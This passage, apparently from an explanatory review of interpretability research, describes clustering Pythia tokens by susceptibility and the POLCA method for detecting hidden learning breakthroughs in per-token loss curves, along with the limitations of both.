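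The team did this for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, Pythia's training data. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with low **conductance**, which is roughly the number of edges leaving a group divided by the sum of its nodes' degrees. The sea words have a conductance of 1/7 in the two-triangle graph and 3/7 in the rewired graph. To find a group, the algorithm ranks nodes using a version of PageRank started from one seed node, then takes the top nodes down to the point where conductance is lowest. It removes that group and repeats the process. The team used UMAP only for illustration.

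They found 510 clusters. Asterisks that mean multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks that mark italics. The words *will*, *must*, *should* and *would* shared a cluster, and another contained months and seasons. In most of the 30 random clusters they checked, a single theme described more than 90 per cent of the members.

The explanation resembles the eigenvector theory of word embeddings. The table of every token's probability after every context splits into modes, and tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar strengths in these modes. The team proves that a susceptibility vector is a sum of the model's responses to the modes, weighted by these strengths. But nobody knows the full table for real text, so the team couldn't check which modes produce the clusters.

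Two comparisons suggest that the clusters aren't artifacts of the method. For 259 of the 510 clusters, a sparse autoencoder trained on the larger Pythia-70M had a feature that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens. The clusters also had a conductance well below 1 in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, compared with about 1 for random groups. Clustering the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, perhaps because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in those models. All these models were trained on the Pile, so these comparisons can't identify which part of the data produces a cluster. A direct test would be to train a model without Markdown text and see whether the cluster for italics disappears.

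### Hidden steps in the loss

Susceptibilities of a finished model don't show when it learned a pattern. The theories of word2vec and of the quanta model predict that it learns patterns in separate steps, which can add up to a smooth loss curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to recover such steps from the loss on individual tokens. One token may depend on several skills, so they also split each change in its loss by the direction in which the weights moved:

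$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\approx\sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle .$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at checkpoint $t$, and each $b$ is a direction in which the loss curved sharply at some checkpoint. The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for this curvature. Adding up the changes gives each token one curve per direction. The team discarded directions along which the average loss didn't fall, then clustered tokens with similar curves.

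They tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digits of the answer by position. It didn't separate the digits that need a carry, which made up at most 51 per cent of any cluster. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97 per cent carries. POLCA produces clusters for many directions, so some of this advantage could come from having more clusters to choose from. But the second direction alone gave a cluster with 90 per cent carries, which is hard to attribute to luck.

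In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 remaining directions had at least one cluster that one or two parts of speech could mostly describe. One such cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, the curve for noun phrases that rename the noun before them mirrored the curve for similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Common parts of speech could fit some clusters by chance, so a count for random groups of tokens would make the 22 easier to interpret.

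The team defines the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and calls the breakthrough hidden if this happens after the overall loss has flattened. By that measure, 36 per cent of the POLCA clusters in the addition task had hidden breakthroughs, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. However, even a curve that contains only noise has a point of greatest acceleration, so the shape of each curve matters as well as the count. The method also needs frequent checkpoints (one every 20 steps for the addition model) and computationally intensive curvature calculations, which is why the team tested it only on small models.
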